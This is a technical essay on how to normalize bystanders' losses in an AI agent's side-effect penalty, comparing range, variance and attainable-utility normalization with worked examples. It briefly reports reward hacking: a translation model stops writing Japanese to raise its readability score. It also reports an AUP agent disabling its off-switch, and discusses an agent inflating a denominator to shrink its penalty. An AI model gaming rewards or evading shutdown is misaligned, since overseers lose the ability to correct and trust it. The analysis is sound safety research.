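Only the best and worst values affect the normalizer, so an error in either one rescales all of that person's losses. Suppose the agent mistakenly values one of Ben's good outcomes at 30 instead of 10, and none of the three plans involves this outcome. His range triples, and his losses under P and R fall to about 0.17 and 0.10. The sum rule now gives R a penalty of 0.30 and Q a penalty of 0.40, so the agent switches from Q to R. Any mistaken value above 15 would have caused this switch. An error about an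 outcome in the middle of his range would not change the normalizer if the mistaken value stayed within that range.

Random errors in the agent's estimates also tend to inflate the range, which makes a person's losses look smaller. If a bystander doesn't care which of ten outcomes occurs, but the agent's estimates contain independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the estimated range will average about 3.1 rather than 0. With 100 outcomes, it will average about 5. The people the agent knows least about are therefore likely to get too little protection.

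A designer could instead use two outcomes that are easier to learn about than the best and worst. *Fair Utilitarianism* describes a scaling that gives a "good" option the value 1 and a "bad" option the value 0. These are usually, but not necessarily, the best and worst options. If they are not, a loss can exceed 1.

### Two-level and outlier preferences

MacAskill and colleagues object that the range depends only on the extremes, not on how values are distributed between them. Their example is about moral uncertainty, where one person is unsure which moral theory is right. Sophie gives 1 percent credence to an absolutist theory that forbids lying and 99 percent to a utilitarian theory. The utilitarian theory is bounded, so nothing can be better than ten billion happy lives or worse than ten billion lives of agony. A murderer comes to the door, and Sophie can save her family by lying.

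The absolutist theory has roughly two levels, permissible and forbidden, so the difference between lying and not lying spans its whole range. On the utilitarian theory, even the death of a family covers only a tiny fraction of the range. Under range normalization, Sophie should therefore not lie, even if her credence in absolutism were 0.000001 percent. MacAskill and colleagues consider this reason enough to reject the method.

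Half of Ben's outcomes are worth 10 and half are worth 0, so a drop from 10 to 0 is a loss of 1. Dan, an invented fourth bystander, has ten outcomes worth 0, 48, 49, 50, 50, 50, 50, 51, 52 and 100. Leaving aside the two outliers, the most Dan can lose is 4 out of 100, or 0.04. Under the sum rule, 25 people like Dan would each have to lose 0.04 to match Ben's loss of 1.

Whether this is wrong depends on why Ben has only two levels. If he cares about one thing and the agent destroys it, nothing worse can happen to him, so a loss of 1 seems fair. But he may instead have two levels because the agent's model of him records only whether he is satisfied. Replacing a detailed model of Dan with one that crude would greatly increase his protection against ordinary losses, although Dan himself had not changed.

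The bystander version is also less extreme than Sophie's dilemma. In her dilemma, a theory with almost no credence overrules one she is nearly certain of, whereas Ben is a real person and counts once, like everyone else. MacAskill and colleagues make the related point that a theory, unlike a person, arguably can't be treated unfairly.

### Sen's objection

In a 1970 passage that MacAskill and colleagues quote, the economist Amartya Sen questioned whether the zero-one rule has any special claim to fairness, since other rules are just as symmetric. For example, one could give each person's worst option a value of 0 and make the values of all their options add up to 1. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (Aziz, 2019) describes values that add up to 1 for each person as the standard assumption in many papers on voting and on dividing goods.

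When everyone has the same number of options, Sen's rule has the same effect as dividing by the gap between a person's average and worst values. The philosopher Andrew Sepielli suggested the gap between the best and average values. Both alternatives change what the agent does in the example:

| Normalizer | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Sum rule favours | Maximin rule favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst | 100 | 10 | 40 | Q | R |
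| Average minus worst | 90 | 5 | 18 | Q | Q |
| Best minus average | 10 | 5 | 22 | R | R |

MacAskill and colleagues answer that these two alternatives treat mirror-image value functions differently. Ana has nine outcomes worth 100 and one worth 0, while her mirror image has nine worth 0 and one worth 100. Sen's rule would divide Ana's losses by 90 and her mirror image's by 10, so a loss of 40 would count nine times as much for the mirror image. Sepielli's rule has the opposite bias. Range normalization divides both people's losses by 100.

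This disposes of Sen's example but not of his argument, since the standard deviation also treats mirror images alike.

### The case for a cap

The best defence of range normalization is that its cap on each person's loss is fair. MacAskill and colleagues mention the "utility monster", a person with such strong preferences that an agent adding up raw values would sacrifice everyone else to spare that person a small loss. Under range normalization, a utility monster's loss of everything counts as 1, so two other people who each lose 0.6 outweigh it. The cap also protects the other bystanders if the agent has learned one person's values in a hugely inflated unit.

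Karni and Weymark state the fairness assumption as an impartiality axiom, which covers cases where two people disagree about two options and everyone else is indifferent. If both would lose the same fraction of their range by not getting their way, society must be indifferent too. Given this axiom, it takes only a few lines to prove that the two people have equal weights. By Harsanyi's theorem, society maximizes a weighted sum of people's range-normalized utilities, so it can be indifferent between two equal losses only if their weights are equal.

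The drawback is that the method treats people as having equal capacities for well-being "even if they do not", as Karni and Weymark put it. A person in constant pain may lose much more from a broken medical device than a healthy neighbour could lose from anything in the reference set, yet both losses would count as 1. According to Weintraub, the philosopher Daniel Hausman calls the zero-one rule unfair in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*. Karni and Weymark defend equal capacity as an ethical principle, following the economist Lionel Robbins, who wrote in 1938 that it did not rest on scientific demonstration.

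## Variance normalization: equal spread

Variance normalization divides each bystander's loss by the standard deviation of that person's values over the reference set:

normalized loss of i = Lᵢ / σᵢ, with σᵢ = √(Σ wⱼ (Vᵢ(j) − mᵢ)²)

Here wⱼ is the weight of outcome j and mᵢ is the weighted average of the person's values. The standard deviation σᵢ measures how far the values typically lie from that average. Dividing by σᵢ cancels the arbitrary unit, as dividing by the range does.

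Ana's average is 90. Nine of her outcomes lie 10 above it and one lies 90 below, so her variance is 0.9 × 10² + 0.1 × 90² = 900 and her standard deviation is 30. The same calculation gives 5 for Ben and 18 for Chloe.

| | Normalizer | Loss under P | Loss under Q | Loss under R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 30 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| Ben | 5 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Chloe | 18 | 0.17 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | | 2.50 | 1.33 | 1.27 |
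| Largest loss | | 1.33 | 1.33 | 0.67 |

Both rules favour R, though the sum rule does so only narrowly, and it favoured Q under range normalization. The sum rule favours R as long as one of Ben's points counts for less than about 6.7 of Ana's. One of his points counts for 10 of hers when we normalize by range, and for 6 when we normalize by standard deviation.

### Equal distance from indifference

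In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, MacAskill and colleagues start from a "principle of equal say", which says that if someone finds two moral theories equally credible, the theories should have equal influence on what that person does. Applied to people, the principle gives each bystander equal influence on the agent. The paper assumes this aim and gives two arguments for normalizing by the standard deviation.

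One builds on the geometry behind range normalization, in which a person's values over n equally weighted outcomes form a point and indifferent people's points have the form (c, c, …, c). Everyone starts out indifferent to everything, with the same amount of credit, and spends it by moving away from indifference. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance from Vᵢ to (c, c, …, c) is √(Σ (Vᵢ(j) − c)²), which is smallest when c is the person's average value.
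2. At that point the distance equals √n × σᵢ. For Ben it is √10 × 5, or about 15.8.
3. Dividing each person's values by σᵢ therefore puts everyone at the same distance, √n, from indifference.

The published proof equates the distance with the standard deviation, leaving out a factor of √n. This doesn't affect the result, because n is the same for everyone.

The premise doing the work is the choice of Euclidean distance. Other distances lead to other normalizers:

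| Distance between two points | Nearest indifferent point | Resulting normalizer | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the differences | Median value | Mean absolute deviation around the median | 10 | 5 | 14.8 |
| Euclidean | Average value | Standard deviation | 30 | 5 | 18 |
| Largest difference | Midpoint of best and worst | Half the range | 50 | 5 | 20 |

Ben's normalizer is 5 in every row, while Ana's grows from 10 to 50. Her one bad outcome has little effect on the average absolute deviation, has more effect when the deviations are squared, and determines the range by itself. The sum rule picks R with the first two normalizers and Q with the third.

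MacAskill and colleagues support Euclidean distance by pointing out that it is the only distance in this family that treats all directions in the space alike. It is not obvious why that should matter for bystanders, since most directions correspond to odd mixtures of outcomes.

### Equal voting power

The other argument is based on voting power, the chance that one person's vote decides an election when nothing is known about how others will vote. Suppose an agent has already combined people's values into a total S(x) for each option x. It then gives a small extra weight p to a bystander with value function V, so the total becomes (1 − p)S + pV.

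Say this bystander prefers x to y. The extra weight changes the agent's choice between them only if S favoured y by less than p/(1 − p) × (V(x) − V(y)). When p is small, the chance of such a near-tie is about

f × p × (V(x) − V(y))

where f measures how common near-ties are. The chance of being decisive is therefore proportional to the gap between x and y in the bystander's own values.

Averaged over all pairs of options, a person's chance of being decisive is proportional to their mean absolute difference, the average gap between two of their values drawn at random. A designer who wants everyone to have the same chance should divide each person's values by that number. It is 18 for Ana, 5 for Ben and 18 for Chloe, and both rules again favour R.

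MacAskill and colleagues think the chance of being decisive is not enough, because getting one's way about a pinprick matters less than getting one's way about a million deaths. They multiply that chance by what the person gains, which is again V(x) − V(y). Someone with twice the gap is twice as likely to tip the decision and gains twice as much from doing so, which makes the expected benefit four times as large. The expected benefit is therefore proportional to the squared gap. The average squared gap between two random draws is twice the variance, so giving everyone the same expected benefit means giving their value functions the same variance.

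Weighting by stakes separates variance normalization from the mean absolute difference. But saying that two people gain equally requires a common unit, which the argument is supposed to provide. MacAskill and colleagues get around this by measuring the gains in the same normalized units that the agent uses for its decisions. Each method is then tested in its own units, and only variance normalization passes. Someone with an independent measure of what people gain, such as years of healthy life, need not accept that test.

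The proof also assumes ignorance about S, so that near-ties are equally common for every pair of options. If a robot's close decisions nearly always concern noise rather than injury, then gaps between noisy and quiet outcomes should count for more, and the ordinary variance is the wrong measure of spread. The argument also requires the penalty to sum bystanders' losses, because under the maximin rule, a little extra weight on someone whose loss is not the largest has no effect.

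MacAskill and colleagues tentatively conclude that the standard deviation is the best normalizer, because it follows from what they consider the most natural version of both arguments. The forum post *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, which reports on joint work with the same three philosophers, is more guarded and says that "in a certain sense, this work failed", because the group found no clear winner.

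Another forum post, *Normalising utility as willingness to pay*, interprets most normalizers as the most utility someone would give up to switch from one outcome to another. The range is what they would give up to replace the worst possible decisions with the best ones. The gap between the best and average values, which Sepielli suggested, is what they would give up to learn their own preferences if they otherwise had to choose at random. Ana would give up only 10, since a random choice already gives her 90 on average, while Chloe would give up 22. This interpretation gives the gap a clear meaning, but normalizing by it still treats mirror-image value functions unequally.

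### Rare disasters

Suppose a bystander loses L in a share p of the reference outcomes and is unaffected in the rest. The variance of that person's values is p(1 − p)L², so the full loss measures

L / σ = 1 / √(p(1 − p))

The size of L has cancelled out, and only the rarity of the disaster is left.

| Share of outcomes with the disaster | Full loss, range normalization | Full loss, variance normalization |
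|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 3.3 |
| 0.01 | 1 | about 10 |

Variance normalization changes what the agent does at the building site, where range normalization led it to crush one neighbour to spare two others an afternoon of drilling. Suppose the crushing happens in 1 of 100 reference outcomes and the drilling noise in 50. The crushing then counts as about 10 for the one neighbour and the noise as 2 for each of the other two, so under both rules the agent accepts the noise rather than crush anyone.

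It does so only because crushing is rare in the reference set. If the noise also occurred in just 1 outcome in 100, it would count as 10 for each neighbour who heard it, and the sum rule would again favour the crushing. The formula also has the same value for p and 1 − p, so losing a rare benefit counts as much as suffering an equally rare harm. If a bystander holds a winning raffle ticket in 1 outcome in 100, and the agent shreds the ticket in that outcome, the loss is about 10.

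Most plans only change the chance of a disaster. A plan that raises the chance by q causes an expected loss of q / √(p(1 − p)). If the baseline chance is also p, doubling it causes an expected loss of about 0.1 when p is 0.01 and 0.33 when p is 0.1. Doubling the risk of the more common disaster therefore adds more to the penalty, even though the rarer one counts for more when it happens.

For n equally weighted outcomes, a fall from a person's best value to their worst always measures between 2 and √(2n). It measures 2 when half the values are at the top and half at the bottom, as Ben's are, because every value then lies half the range from the average and no arrangement has a larger spread. (With an odd number of outcomes the minimum is slightly above 2.) It measures √(2n) when one value is at the top, one is at the bottom and all the others lie exactly halfway between. The variance is then

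2 × (range/2)² / n = range² / (2n)

The upper limit is about 4.5 for 10 outcomes, 14 for 100 and 141 for 10,000. Range normalization has a fixed limit of 1, but under variance normalization the limit grows with the number of outcomes, so a person with a few extreme outcomes in a very large reference set can outweigh many others.

Dan, whose values cluster around 50 with outliers at 0 and 100, almost reaches the limit for 10 outcomes. His everyday loss of 4 now counts as 0.18 and Ben's full loss as 2, so it takes about 11 people like Dan to equal Ben's loss, down from 25 under range normalization.

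### Counting the outcomes

Because the standard deviation depends on every outcome, it also depends on how the designer lists them. Suppose the designer splits Ana's one bad outcome into two that differ only trivially, and gives all eleven outcomes equal weight. Ana's standard deviation rises from 30 to 38.6, while Ben's stays close to 5. The sum rule now gives Q a penalty of 1.04 and R a penalty of 1.12, so the agent switches to Q even though nobody's range has changed.

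*Moral Uncertainty* (2020) illustrates this objection with two theories that each have a variance of 54 over four options. Splitting one option in two raises the variances to 59.2 and 66.2, so the theories no longer have equal influence. The remedy is to give each option a weight and divide that weight between the new versions when the option is split. If the two versions of Ana's bad outcome each get a weight of 0.05, her standard deviation stays at 30.

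If the weights are the agent's current probabilities, which are a natural choice, everyone's normalizer changes as the agent learns. An agent could then take an action knowing it would later wish it had chosen differently. MacAskill and colleagues therefore prefer the probabilities held before any evidence arrived. They also want the normalizer to cover all the decisions that might arise. *Moral Uncertainty* leans towards using only the available options, since nobody can survey every conceivable option.

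Using only the options at hand can send the agent in circles. Take three equally weighted bystanders and three options:

| | Option A | Option B | Option C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bystander | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second bystander | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Third bystander | 1 | 2 | 0 |

When only two options are available, any statistical normalization gives everyone the same gap between them, so adding up the normalized values amounts to a majority vote. B beats A, C beats B, and A beats C, each time by two to one. MacAskill and colleagues use the same values, with slightly unequal weights, to argue for the wider reference set. Gustafsson adds in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that variance normalization can prescribe a series of choices that every theory under consideration ranks below the opposite series.

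One advantage of weights is that a value function with no worst value, and therefore an infinite range, can still have a finite variance if very bad outcomes have small enough weights. For example, if a loss of 1 has weight ½, a loss of 2 has weight ¼, a loss of 3 has weight ⅛ and so on, the variance is 2.

### Errors in learned values

An agent that learns value functions from behaviour makes errors that add spread to its estimates. If the errors are independent of the true values and have standard deviation s, the person's estimated variance is on average σ² + s², so the agent divides by roughly √(σ² + s²) instead of the true standard deviation σ. If s equals σ, the person's losses count about 29 percent less than they should.

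In the example, suppose the agent estimates the losses under the three plans correctly but makes errors in Ana's values over the reference set. If the standard deviation of those errors exceeds about 14.5, her normalizer exceeds 33.3 and the sum rule switches from R to Q. Ana then loses 40 instead of 20 because the agent's estimates of her values are less accurate.

Still, errors distort the standard deviation less than the range. The mistaken value of 30 that tripled Ben's range raises his standard deviation only from 5 to 9. Random errors also add about the same amount to the variance however many outcomes there are, while their effect on the range depends on the number of outcomes. A designer who knows how large the errors are can subtract s² from the variance before taking the square root.

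A truly indifferent bystander is harder to handle, because all of the apparent spread in their value function is error. Dividing by that spread gives random error the same weight as anyone else's preferences.

### Variance voting

Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, brought variance normalization into reinforcement learning. Their agent is unsure which moral theory is right and gives each theory i a credence Cᵢ. In state s it takes the action a that maximizes

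Σᵢ Cᵢ × (Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s)) / √(σᵢ² + ε)

Qᵢ(s, a) is the expected value under theory i of taking action a in state s, given the agent's actual policy. μᵢ(s) is the average of Qᵢ over actions, and σᵢ² is its variance across actions, averaged over the states the agent visits. The small constant ε prevents division by zero when all actions are equally good under a theory.

They call this rule variance voting and derive it by giving each theory the same voting budget. The budget caps the sum of the squares of a theory's votes for or against actions. If those votes must be a rescaled copy of the theory's real preferences, it uses up the budget exactly when it divides the preferences by σᵢ. Squaring the votes plays the same role here as Euclidean distance did earlier. If the budget capped the sum of the votes' absolute sizes instead, the same steps would lead to the mean absolute deviation around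 the median.

The test worlds were versions of the trolley problem, in which the agent can divert a runaway trolley away from several people and towards one. A utilitarian theory counts everyone harmed, while a deontological theory counts only harm the agent causes. When Ecoffet and Lehman multiplied the deontological theory's numbers by ten, the agent's choice changed under a plain credence-weighted sum but not under variance voting.

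They then added a "doomsday" action that harms 300 people. Neither theory ever recommended it, yet its presence made the agent stop diverting the trolley in many situations because it shrank the normalized gap between diverting and doing nothing. In a single decision with ten people on the track, adding the action reduces that gap from 2 standard deviations for both theories to 0.06 for the utilitarian theory and 0.22 for the deontological one. Adding a catastrophe to a bystander's reference set weakens that person's protection against ordinary losses in the same way, even if no plan could cause the catastrophe.

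Another problem is that σᵢ² depends on which states the agent visits. Ecoffet and Lehman construct a case in which one policy gives two equally credible theories variances of 1,252 and 1,300. The theory with the smaller variance wins the vote, the agent changes course, and the variances swap places, so learning never converges. Fixing the reference set before training would avoid this.

Later work on moral uncertainty has mostly moved away from the choice of normalizer. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) proposes choosing by the median, or by an average that leaves out extreme values, to stop theories with low credence from dominating. If that average were taken over bystanders instead of theories, it could ignore the person hurt most. *Accounting for Context* (2026) lets credences vary with the situation.

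### Training language models on several rewards

The same normalizer has recently become popular in language-model training. GRPO, a common method, samples several answers to one prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. When developers add several rewards together before normalizing, the one with the largest variance tends to dominate.

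In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) saw this happen when they trained a small Llama model to translate English into readable Japanese. The readability score varied more than the accuracy score, and the model learned to raise it by no longer writing Japanese. Dividing each reward by its own standard deviation before adding them prevented this. An AI judge preferred the resulting translations to those of the untrained model 68.8 percent of the time, compared with 35.6 percent for ordinary GRPO. The researchers also proved that this normalization gives uncorrelated rewards equal influence, meaning that each has the same correlation with the total.

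In a simpler test, three rewards depended on the same underlying quality of each action but had noise with standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. Their method learned to improve all three, while ordinary GRPO improved the two less noisy ones slowly or not at all. Reducing the weight of the noisiest reward makes sense here because the rewards largely measure the same thing. Bystanders' value functions measure different people's interests, so the same reduction gives less protection to the people the agent understands least.

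When a model answers a question correctly with probability p and gets a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, the variance of the reward is p(1 − p) (*Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, 2026), the same formula as for rare disasters. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that, in an idealized setting, dividing by the standard deviation amounts to maximizing a multiple of arcsin √p, whose slope is proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)), instead of p. A small improvement on a question the model gets right 1 percent of the time therefore counts about five times as much as the same improvement on one it gets right half the time.

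Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, also normalize each reward separately. Developers can then multiply the normalized rewards by weights, much as a designer might apply caring coefficients to normalized losses. But when one goal was much easier than another, the model often pursued the easy one regardless of the weights. Giving the easy reward only after the model had met a threshold on the hard one worked better. *Decomposer* (2026) uses GDPO to train a model that turns sheet music into programs.

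## Attainable-utility normalization: loss as a share of what a person could have

Attainable-utility normalization divides a bystander's loss by the value that person could still attain if the agent did nothing, so the loss becomes a share of what the person could have had. Unlike range and variance normalization, it does not need a reference set, so the result does not depend on which outcomes a designer puts in one.

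The idea comes from a side-effect penalty called attainable utility preservation (AUP). *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced AUP for a different purpose. The paper addresses the case where designers give an agent the wrong reward function and want to correct it later. A factory robot with a faulty goal may break expensive equipment before anyone notices, and correcting the goal doesn't mend the equipment. Since nobody knows the right goal in advance, the agent tries to stay able to pursue a set of other goals, called auxiliary reward functions. Spilled paint, for example, gets in the way of every goal that needs a clean floor.

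For auxiliary goal i, let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most total reward the agent could collect by taking action a in state s and then pursuing goal i as well as possible. This is the goal's attainable utility. The penalty compares each action with doing nothing for one step, written ∅:

PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

The penalty applies to increases in attainable utility as well as decreases. An agent about to be shut down could raise its attainable utilities by disabling the off-switch, and a penalty on decreases alone would not discourage that.

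The auxiliary functions have arbitrary units, for the same reason that bystanders' value functions do. Turner and his co-authors wanted the penalty to be "roughly invariant" to the size of the numbers, so they divided it by

SCALE(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

which is everything the agent could still attain, over all the auxiliary goals, after a step of doing nothing. This form of SCALE requires every auxiliary reward to be positive. The agent then maximizes

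R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

where R is the task reward and λ sets how cautious the agent is.

### What SCALE did in the experiments

The 2019 experiments used five small grid worlds. In one, the agent had to reach a goal square without pushing a crate into a corner, where it would be permanently stuck. In another, it had to avoid bumping into a person pacing back and forth. Thirty auxiliary functions gave every state a random reward between 0 and 1, and λ was 0.67. The random functions contained no information about crates or people, yet the agent avoided both side effects, and as few as five functions were enough. A version that planned with a perfect model of each world got the best outcome in all five, while a version that learned without a model failed in one, where it disabled its off-switch.

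When λ was above 1, the agent never finished its task. Reaching the goal square earned a reward of 1 but ended the episode, after which the agent could earn nothing from any auxiliary goal. Every Qᵢ for that last move was therefore 0, which made the penalty equal to SCALE and their ratio 1. The agent's reward for finishing was 1 − λ, which is 0.33 at λ = 0.67 and negative for any λ above 1.

SCALE gives λ a stable meaning. The threshold was the same in different worlds and with different random functions, and multiplying all thirty functions by 20 would not have changed it.

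### One denominator for everyone

This example replaces the auxiliary functions with the three bystanders' value functions and counts only losses. The baseline values are 100 for Ana, 10 for Ben and 4 for Chloe, so SCALE is their sum, 114. Plan P gets a penalty of 48/114 ≈ 0.42, plan Q gets 0.35 and plan R gets 0.20.

Ana still supplies 40 of the 48 points under plan P, or 83 percent. Dividing every plan's total by the same number can't change the plans' order, so the agent still prefers R, as it did on the raw numbers. If it had learned Ben's values in units 20 times as large, SCALE would be 304, Q would get 0.13 and R would get 0.26. The agent would switch to Q, as it did without SCALE.

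A little algebra shows where the weights come from:

ΣLᵢ / ΣVᵢ = Σ (Vᵢ / ΣV) × (Lᵢ / Vᵢ)

where Vᵢ is person i's baseline value and ΣV is the sum over everyone. The shared denominator averages people's proportional losses, but it weights each person by the size of their numbers. Ana gets 88 percent of the weight, Ben 9 percent and Chloe 3.5 percent. This was no problem in the grid worlds, where the auxiliary functions were random draws from the same distribution and none of them stood for a person.

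People whom the agent doesn't affect also change the penalty. If ten neighbours are added with baselines of 100 each, and they lose nothing under any plan, SCALE rises to 1,114. The penalty for plan P then drops from 0.42 to 0.04, although Ana, Ben and Chloe lose as much as before. A robot in a crowded building would therefore be less careful with each person than the same robot in a nearly empty one.

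### A denominator for each bystander

The obvious repair is to divide each person's loss by that person's own baseline value:

normalized loss of i = Lᵢ / Vᵢ(baseline)

Nobody seems to have proposed this extension of AUP to bystanders. All the figures for it below are calculated from the definition, not taken from experiments. The penalty used by Tong and colleagues is fairly similar, since it averages the decreases in several value functions, but it doesn't divide each decrease by its own denominator. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that AUP protects the agent's own options, whereas this extension protects the bystanders' options.

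| | Normalizer | Loss under P | Loss under Q | Loss under R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 100 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Ben | 10 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Chloe | 4 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | | 1.65 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Largest loss | | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

The sum rule favours Q and the maximin rule favours R, as under range normalization. Ana's and Ben's normalizers are the same as before, because each starts from their best outcome and has a worst outcome worth 0. Chloe's normalizer is 4 instead of 40, so her loss under P counts ten times as much.

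Multiplying Ben's function by 20 now changes nothing, because his loss and his baseline grow by the same factor. This normalization also avoids some of the problems with reference sets. Splitting one of Ana's outcomes in two has no effect, and neither does mistakenly valuing one of Ben's other outcomes at 30, an error that tripled his range.

Using a separate denominator for each person changes the meaning of λ. If no value can fall below zero, nobody can lose more than their baseline, so each person's normalized loss is at most 1 and the sum for three people can reach 3. Suppose plan P were the only way to do a task worth 1, with λ at 0.67. Under the shared denominator, the task's value minus the penalty would be 1 − 0.67 × 0.42 ≈ 0.72, so the agent would go ahead. With separate denominators, the result would be about −0.11, so the agent would do nothing. Dividing the sum by the number of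 bystanders brings the maximum back to 1, and the agent goes ahead again.

### Where zero is

Chloe loses three quarters of what she has only if a value of 0 means having nothing. If we add 96 to all her values, her baseline becomes 100 and her loss stays at 3. Her normalized loss then falls from 0.75 to 0.03, although she would still make all the same choices. Similarly, 20 °C is not twice as warm as 10 °C, because 0 °C does not mean no heat.

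It is easy to introduce such a constant by accident. If γ is 0.99 and the steps continue forever, an extra reward of 0.96 at every step, regardless of what happens, adds 0.96 / (1 − 0.99) = 96 to every value. An agent that learns Chloe's rewards from her behaviour can't tell whether they include that extra reward.

A much smaller constant is enough to change the agent's choice of plan. Adding more than 5 to Ben's values lowers his normalized loss under R enough that the sum rule picks R instead of Q. Range and variance normalization don't have this problem.

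Subtracting a constant is worse. If we subtract 4 from all of Chloe's values, her baseline becomes 0 and we can't divide by it. If we subtract 5, her baseline becomes −1, which turns her loss of 3 into a normalized loss of −3. The total for plan P is then 0.40 + 0.50 − 3 = −2.10, so under the sum rule the agent picks P, the only plan that harms all three people. Values are mostly negative in the test worlds of Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, so this normalizer would often reward the agent there for doing harm.

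Some quantities do have a natural zero, such as hours of access to a working oven. AUP had one as well, because nothing was attainable once the episode had ended. Where there is none, a designer could name a floor, a state that stands for having nothing, and divide by the distance to it:

normalized loss of i = Lᵢ / (Vᵢ(baseline) − Vᵢ(floor))

A constant added to a person's value function now cancels out. With each person's worst outcome as the floor, the three normalizers are still 100, 10 and 4. But the designer has to choose a floor for everyone, and the result is only as fair as that choice. Potential shaping can still distort the ratio.

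Even when zero is in the right place, the size of a value can be a poor guide to the differences that matter. *An Augmented Lagrangian Approach to Lifted Bellman Linear Programming* (2026) provides a parallel from ordinary reinforcement learning. Its agents balanced a term for the value of their actions, Q, against a term for imitating recorded behaviour, with one fixed weight for ten environments. Dividing the value term by the typical size of Q raised the best average score only from 24.5 to 29.5. Dividing it by the typical gap between an action's value and the state's value raised the score to 49.3. Relative to Q, that gap was 15 times as large in some environments as in others, so dividing by Q left the two terms badly matched.

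Turner considered a similar change to AUP in 2020. He noticed that as an agent becomes more powerful, its attainable utility rises, and the same change incurs a smaller penalty. His alternative denominator was the value the agent gives up by doing nothing for one step, which is a difference, so constants cancel. This works poorly for bystanders, because most of them lose nothing when a robot stands still, so the denominator would be zero.

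### People with little left

A one-point loss counts as 0.25 for Chloe and 0.01 for Ana. If Chloe's baseline were 0.04, losing all of it would count as much as Ana losing 100 points.

Someone who gives priority to the badly off may welcome extra weight for Chloe, but a low value function doesn't always mean that a person is badly off. It includes only future rewards. A cook who is about to leave for the day has hardly any kitchen rewards ahead of her, so a robot that holds her up for the last minute takes nearly all of them, and her normalized loss is close to 1. A cook who has just arrived and loses an hour of an eight-hour shift has a normalized loss of about 0.13.

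Small denominators also magnify errors in the estimated baseline. If the agent's estimate of Chloe's baseline is off by up to 2 in either direction, but its estimate of her loss is right, a loss of 1 counts as anything from 0.17 to 0.50. The same error for Ana makes almost no difference.

### Raising the denominator first

AUP recalculates SCALE in every state, so the agent's actions can affect it. Suppose a robot gives Chloe a key to a professional kitchen across town, which she could use but never will. The value she could attain rises from 4 to 40, and a penalty that counts only losses ignores this gain. If the robot later breaks something worth 3 to her, the loss counts as 0.075 instead of 0.75. With a shared denominator, giving Chloe the key would also reduce the penalty for harming Ana and Ben.

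The original AUP penalty partly protects against this because it penalizes increases. With Chloe's own baseline as the denominator, giving her the key would count as a change of |40 − 4| / 4 = 9. But the same rule would stop the robot from doing her a real favour.

Another defence is to take the denominator from a world in which the agent never acted, since nothing the agent does can change that world. The example with Ana, Ben and Chloe works this way. Only the denominator needs to come from that world; the loss can still use a new comparison at each step. But the denominator can go out of date. If Chloe's prospects improve permanently, the agent still divides her loss by 4.

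### A mild action as the unit

Turner and colleagues also gave designers the option of dividing by the penalty for some mild action instead. A loss of 7 would then be seven times the loss that action causes.

Setting SCALE to the penalty for the mild action provably removes the zero problem. Suppose we replace every auxiliary reward function X with cX + b, using the same positive c and the same b for all of them. Each Q-value becomes cQ + b/(1 − γ). The constant cancels when we subtract one Q-value from another, so every action's penalty, including the mild action's, is multiplied by c, and the ratio stays the same. The version of SCALE that adds up attainable values lacks this property, because b/(1 − γ) stays in the denominator.

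The proposition covers one transformation applied to all the functions together. It doesn't say what happens if Ben's function is in one unit and Ana's in another, and a shared denominator again fails in that case. But we can apply the result to one person at a time:

normalized loss of i = Lᵢ(plan) / Lᵢ(mild action)

Any multiplier or constant in person i's function now cancels out, whatever the units of the others.

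Suppose the mild action is ten minutes of vacuum-cleaner noise, which lowers Ana's value by 1, Ben's by 0.5 and Chloe's by 0.1. Under plan R, Ana loses 20 noise units and Ben loses 6, a total of 26. Under plan Q, Ana loses 40. Both rules rank R above Q.

This treats the noise as equally bad for all three. If Ben is hard of hearing and the noise lowers his value by only 0.05, his loss under R becomes 60 units, the total becomes 80, and both rules switch to Q. The plans and Ben's stake in them are unchanged, but he gets ten times the protection against every kind of loss because the noise bothers him less. A bystander whose migraines make the noise agonizing gets less protection against everything else. Someone who doesn't mind the noise at all has a normalizer of zero.

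A designer could average over several mild actions, such as noise, a blocked doorway and a short wait, so that one unusual sensitivity matters less. That would not help a person who is sensitive to all of them. The small losses that mild actions cause are also hard to estimate from behaviour. If the agent's estimate for Ben could be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75, his weight could vary by a factor of three.

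The agent may be able to tamper with this unit too. In an early design of AUP, Turner used the effect of making one paperclip as the unit and added a prohibitive penalty for any action expected to increase that effect. A critic objected that this would probably rule out about half of all actions, since almost anything an agent does slightly increases or decreases the effect.

### Versions without SCALE

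Later work on AUP mostly dropped the denominator. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) moved from grid worlds with dozens of states to a game with billions. It divided the penalty by the number of auxiliary functions, which does not correct for differences in their units, and usually used only one function. A single function avoids the problem of choosing relative weights, but λ no longer has a fixed threshold at 1. The paper raised λ gradually from 0.001 to 0.1 during training. In tests with higher final values, the agent became more conservative at 0.5 and stopped moving beyond that.

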